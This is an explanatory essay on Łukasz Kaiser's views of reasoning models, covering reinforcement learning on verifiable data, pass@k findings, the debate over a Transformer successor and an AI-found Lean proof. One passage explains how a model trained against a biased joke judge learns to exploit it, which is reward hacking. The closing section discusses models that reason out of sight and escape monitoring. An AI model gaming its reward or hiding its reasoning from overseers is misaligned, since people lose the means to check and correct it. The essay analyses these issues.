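Seventeen thousand problems is very little data compared with the internet, but a reasoning model trained on them doesn't learn mathematics from them alone, because it has already been pre-trained on far more text. *LIMO* (2025) argues explicitly that a small number of worked examples is enough because pre-training has already supplied a vast amount of mathematics. Kaiser said that he would like reasoning models to start from weaker pre-trained models than they do now.

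Some of the gain also comes from computation while answering, because OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting. The scores support a narrower claim than Kaiser's, that a model already pre-trained on a lot of text needs few additional problems to become much better at mathematics. To test his broader claim, researchers would have to pre-train models on, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the same text, give each the same reinforcement learning, and compare how much data the models needed in total to reach the same score.

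### What reinforcement learning adds

If so few problems are enough, the models may already have had the ability. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

A made-up example with two problems shows why k matters. The base model, before reinforcement learning, solves each problem on 2% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only the first, so pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

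Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' results. When the researchers read a base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

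This would explain the small amount of data, and it is close to Kaiser's own view. When asked at the Forum how Transformers organise concepts, he said that pre-training probably builds some such structure and that reinforcement learning "kind of learns to use it better". Reinforcement learning is still a real improvement, because a user with 256 answers and no answer key can't tell which one is right.

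Zhang and colleagues identified where in the text the improvement arises. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35%. Each substituted token changes everything that follows, and the responses became almost twice as long, so a few decisions about how to proceed can account for most of the gain. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is consistent with this, showing that training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

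Even so, the training does more than make a model's most likely answers likelier. Zhang and colleagues did that directly with a sampling method and found no consistent gain on AIME. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested reinforcement learning both for making likely answers likelier and for rewarding correct ones. In models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the first approach gave limited gains, while rewarding correct answers gave larger and more stable ones.

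It is harder to settle whether reinforcement learning can produce solutions that were previously out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can, by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time will complete a ten-step solution about six times in a million, so 256 attempts would almost never produce one. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. It is partly a matter of definition whether that counts as a new ability or a better use of old ones.

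The obstacle, as in the training example, is that the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the ceiling that Yue and colleagues found to this obstacle, and argues that a better sequence of training problems can raise it. The narrowing may be avoidable too. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines a method that protects the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. It reports that most of the method's advantage comes from not losing that ability, though the tests cover one family of models and two benchmarks.

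The answer probably also depends on the base model. In *LUMOS* (2026), reinforcement learning seemed to build real ability in a 7-billion-parameter model, but at 32 billion parameters its only advantage was more efficient sampling. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely on problems at the edge of what the base model can do. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model at large k, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 includes no such comparison.

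## What he says is still missing, and what may replace the Transformer

In October 2025 Kaiser told the OpenAI Forum that reasoning models still have weaknesses. They write their chain of thought one token at a time, that whole chain has to fit in the context, and reinforcement learning works only when it starts from a good pre-trained model. But he thought the "key issue" was that they can learn only from verifiable data.

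### A joke has no answer key

Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. To show what this leaves out, Kaiser imagined ChatGPT going to a bar. He said a night out takes a lot of planning, though people don't think of it as research. Someone at the bar may have to say something that suits both a friend whose tastes they know from years of conversation and a person they met an hour ago. A joke told on stage has to be original and funny to that night's audience, and no program can mark it right or wrong.

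The obvious workaround is to have the jokes judged by people, or by a model trained on people's opinions, much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's answers. Occasional mistakes by the judge wouldn't ruin the training. If it approves 90% of funny jokes and 10% of unfunny ones, a funny joke still earns nine times as much reward on average as an unfunny one, so the model gets funnier. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the judge approves every joke that mentions the audience's home town, mentioning the town earns an average reward of 1.0 and being funny only 0.9, so the model learns to mention the town. An exact check of a numerical answer gives the model much less opportunity to exploit mistakes like this.

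Kaiser thought the same gap held models back in science. Much of a scientist's work is technical and can be checked, but the larger decisions often rest on intuition and metaphor. His example was his own slides, where he had drawn the RNN, the Transformer and the reasoning model as three snails carrying more and more, although, as he said, there are "no snails in our data centers, hopefully". It's hard to reward a model for finding a correct metaphor because it's unclear what would make one correct.

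Kaiser expected that if reinforcement learning could use any data, the division between it and pre-training would become a "slider". Researchers could do less pre-training, start reinforcement learning from a weaker model and let it make up the difference. At present they can't move the slider far, because most pre-training text contains nothing to verify. A student at Cornell asked whether pre-training followed by reinforcement learning could achieve the field's goals. Kaiser said maybe, if one defines the recipe broadly enough.

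### Thinking in parallel

Kaiser wanted reasoning models to use all the available GPUs in parallel, and said that nobody fully knew how to do this. In the five-cup example from the previous section, a model with one chain of thought follows 10,000 moves by writing down the order of the cups after each one. Ten chains could instead follow 1,000 moves each, all at the same time. Only the first would know the order of the cups at the start of its stretch, but each could work out how its stretch rearranges them. Combining the ten results would take about ten more steps, so the wait would fall from 10,000 steps to about 1,010.

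This would also shorten the context the model has to handle. If each move and each order takes one token, the single chain grows to 20,000 tokens and, by Kaiser's n² measure, requires 400 million comparisons. The ten short chains have 2,000 tokens each and require 40 million comparisons in total. But the model has to detect that the problem can be divided this way, and many problems can't. In a long proof, for example, the tenth step may depend on the result of the ninth.

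Kaiser said that models should learn to divide up their reasoning as part of end-to-end training. He called some methods "quite obvious" but said researchers needed time to make them work and shouldn't give up too early. He doubted that a new network design would solve the main problems. He thought the important choices for reasoning models were what to reward and how to share the credit among the steps of a chain.

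### From "no winter" to doubts about generalisation

In public interviews that autumn he was very optimistic. On the MAD podcast in November 2025 he rejected the idea that AI progress was slowing down. TeamDay's *Lukasz Kaiser* (2025), which summarizes and quotes from a December interview, reports that he expected no AI winter and possibly "a very sharp improvement in the next year or two". It is a third-party summary, but its topics closely match the chapter list of AI Podcast's *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* (2025), which seems to be the same conversation.

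He was optimistic because reasoning models had only just begun to scale and, he said, learn from "an order of magnitude less data", whereas making ordinary Transformers larger runs into the shortage of data. He called GPUs and energy the "ultimate bottleneck" and didn't worry about finding uses for more of them. This is slightly at odds with the Forum talk, where the main obstacle was an unsolved research problem. The two can both be true, since more chips would make reasoning models better at tasks with checkable answers but would not, by themselves, enable a model to judge whether its joke was funny.

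By mid-2026 he was more openly doubtful about the Transformer. The notes to his Unsupervised Learning episode describe him as unsure whether Transformers can generalise as people do, that is, apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. The episode has chapters on generalising in the physical world and on what multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, still lack. He had already illustrated his doubt about generalisation with the self-driving car that couldn't take him to Berkeley. But he was now discussing what might come after the Transformer, whereas in October 2025 he had presented reasoning as the way forward.

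According to the same notes, he uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, every day and has become ten times as productive in his research. That is compatible with the doubt, because programs can be run and tested, but a tenfold gain is a very strong claim. If coding had taken 80% of his time and Codex made it instantaneous, he would be only five times as fast. For him to be ten times as fast, the work that Codex can't speed up, such as choosing a question or waiting for an experiment, must have taken at most 10% of his time before.

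OpenAI's own figure is lower, though it measures something else. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the company counted 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. Even if an agent workday were worth as much as a human one, the company would get about four times the work of its staff alone. An enthusiastic user could easily be well above the average, but "ten times" is probably best read as "a great deal faster".

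### The debate over a successor

On 5 May 2026, Pathway hosted a debate in a boxing ring between Kaiser, Llion Jones, Mathias Lechner and Adrian Kosowski on whether the Transformer was still the best architecture. Jones co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, with Kaiser and co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo research company. Lechner co-founded Liquid AI, which builds small, efficient models. Jones, Lechner and Kosowski all work for companies that develop alternatives to the Transformer.

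Pathway's design, Dragon Hatchling, keeps its short-term memory in the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. These strengths change as the model reads, so the memory doesn't grow with every token as a Transformer's does. Kosowski and colleagues reported in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) that it performed about as well as GPT-2-type Transformers at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, which is far smaller than leading models.

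Liquid AI has built more conservative hybrids that keep some attention layers and replace the rest with short convolutions, which need less compute. Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine departs further from the Transformer. It can vary the number of internal steps it runs before answering, so it can spend longer on a hard problem without writing any tokens. Each of these designs addresses something on Kaiser's list, either the compute needed for a long context or the need to think in words, but none removes the need for verifiable data.

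Kaiser said he would accept a successor to the Transformer that starts out 50 times slower, as long as it has a better scaling curve. How generous this test is depends on how much better the curve must be, but it does help new designs, because they almost always lose to one that thousands of engineers have spent years improving.

Suppose a model's error, measured by its average penalty in next-token prediction, falls with the amount of computation C according to

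error = A × C⁻ᵃ

where A is a constant and a larger exponent a means faster improvement. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured an exponent of about 0.05 for Transformers, which means that ten times the computation reduces the error by 11%. A rival with exponent b that needs 50 times the computation at the start catches up once the amount of computation has grown by a factor of 50^(b/(b−a)).

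| Rival's exponent | Fall in error for ten times the computation | Growth in computation before the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 13% | 16 billion-fold |
| 0.075 | 16% | 125,000-fold |
| 0.10 | 21% | 2,500-fold |

A slightly better curve is therefore useless in practice, and the rival needs a much better one. Its developers would have to demonstrate the advantage with small models, where a difference between 0.05 and 0.06 is easy to mistake for noise. Extrapolating from such curves can also fail badly, as it did with GSM8K.

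The calculation changes if the 50-fold handicap comes from immature engineering, because engineers can then remove much of it without changing the exponent. Freivalds and Liepins's improvements to the Neural GPU, for example, cut its training on multiplication nearly 38-fold. Kaiser also asks whether machines can learn from less data, which suggests plotting the curve against the amount of training data instead. A design that used 50 times the computation but a tenth of the data could fail the first test and still be what he is looking for.

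The debate didn't settle the matter. The Neuron's *What the Transformer vs. Post-Transformer debate revealed about AI's next architecture* (2026) concluded that the answer "was less about one winner" than about the tests that will decide the next architecture.

Kaiser's position at the event was unusual, because he defended the Transformer against a company to which he has ties, though how close they are is not entirely clear. IQ.wiki's *Łukasz Kaiser*, an online encyclopedia entry, calls him Pathway's co-founder, but Pathway lists him only as an investor or adviser. The entry is probably wrong, since a company would almost certainly mention that a Transformer author had founded it. If he is an investor, he would gain from the success of the design he was arguing against, which makes his defence of the Transformer more credible. The host gained publicity for its product whoever won.

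OpenAI has also put more effort into architecture. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, another Transformer author and a former co-leader of Google's Gemini models, to head its architecture research. *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, presents the move as the start of a search for what comes after the Transformer. That may be right, but the job could equally be to improve the Transformer. Either way, OpenAI evidently thinks network design still matters, although Kaiser had played down its importance eight months earlier.

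### What the mathematics of 2026 says about his limits

At the Forum, the mathematician Eduardo Sontag asked when ChatGPT would be able to use Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Kaiser answered that ChatGPT could probably install Lean already, since it can run Python, but that it had been trained on little Lean and wouldn't be very good at it. He hoped this would change within a few months.

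He was also cautious about how much mathematics the models could do. He described how a colleague, "Sebastian" in the transcript, gave a model a research paper and asked it to improve a theorem, which it did in 17 minutes. This was almost certainly Sébastien Bubeck's experiment of August 2025. The paper was about how large the steps of gradient descent can be without its progress ever speeding up from one step to the next. Its authors had proved this for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and the model extended the proof to 1.5/L. The authors' revised version reached 1.75/L, the best possible. Kaiser said that models could now "improve little things like that", but he thought they would have to go beyond mathematics and code and learn from arbitrary data to improve "big things".

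Thirteen months later an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kaiser was right to expect rapid progress with Lean, although the proof came from a competitor's model and doesn't show whether ChatGPT improved within the few months he hoped for.

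The proof supports one half of his view and undermines the other. He claims that models improve fastest where a program can check their work, and AI's progress here fits that claim, because a Lean proof is about as verifiable as data can be. Lean rejects a proof if a single step is wrong, whereas a checker for an AIME problem compares only the final number and may reward a lucky guess. But he had associated work that a program can check with small improvements, and solving the Riemann hypothesis is a big thing, much more than he suggested such work would achieve.

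The proof suggests a smaller role for arbitrary data in mathematics than Kaiser gave it in 2025, even though Lean can't determine which theorems are worth proving and a person may have supplied some of the intuition he thought was missing. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until near the end.

The proof is weaker evidence about learning from little data, because Kaiser had in mind a mathematician with three or four papers to go on, whereas people have been writing about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. It is no evidence about the bar, where no equivalent of Lean exists.

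### Work, risk and safety

Kaiser expects AI to take over tasks before it takes over whole jobs. TeamDay quotes him as saying in December 2025 that reasoning models could probably already do most of the tasks people do on a computer, and that "these tasks are coming fast". He said physical work would take longer. In programming, he said, the models had gone from adequate to really helpful in about three months, and half the time people now asked Codex to write the code first. He dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work) and thinks it matters more that AI can now "work for hours and do something useful".

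This argument has a gap. If AI does nine of the ten tasks in a job, the job still exists, but the employer may need far fewer people to do the tenth task. Automating tasks first can therefore eliminate many jobs, depending on how much more of the work customers want once it becomes cheap.

He has said less about risk. In the December interview he called the improvement he expected "something to almost be a little scared of". He barely discussed safety at the Forum, though OpenAI's summary emphasized it, and he didn't mention regulation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone much further. Constantin reports that in September 2026, on the day OpenAI published its figure for agent-workdays, Pachocki called for the whole industry to slow down.

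One of Kaiser's technical hopes bears on safety. He said it would be nice if models didn't have to do all their thinking inside the context. Much of that thinking is now text, which people can read for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. If models did more of it in internal steps, as Sakana's design does, they might use less memory but would be harder to supervise. Visible reasoning is already an incomplete record. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.
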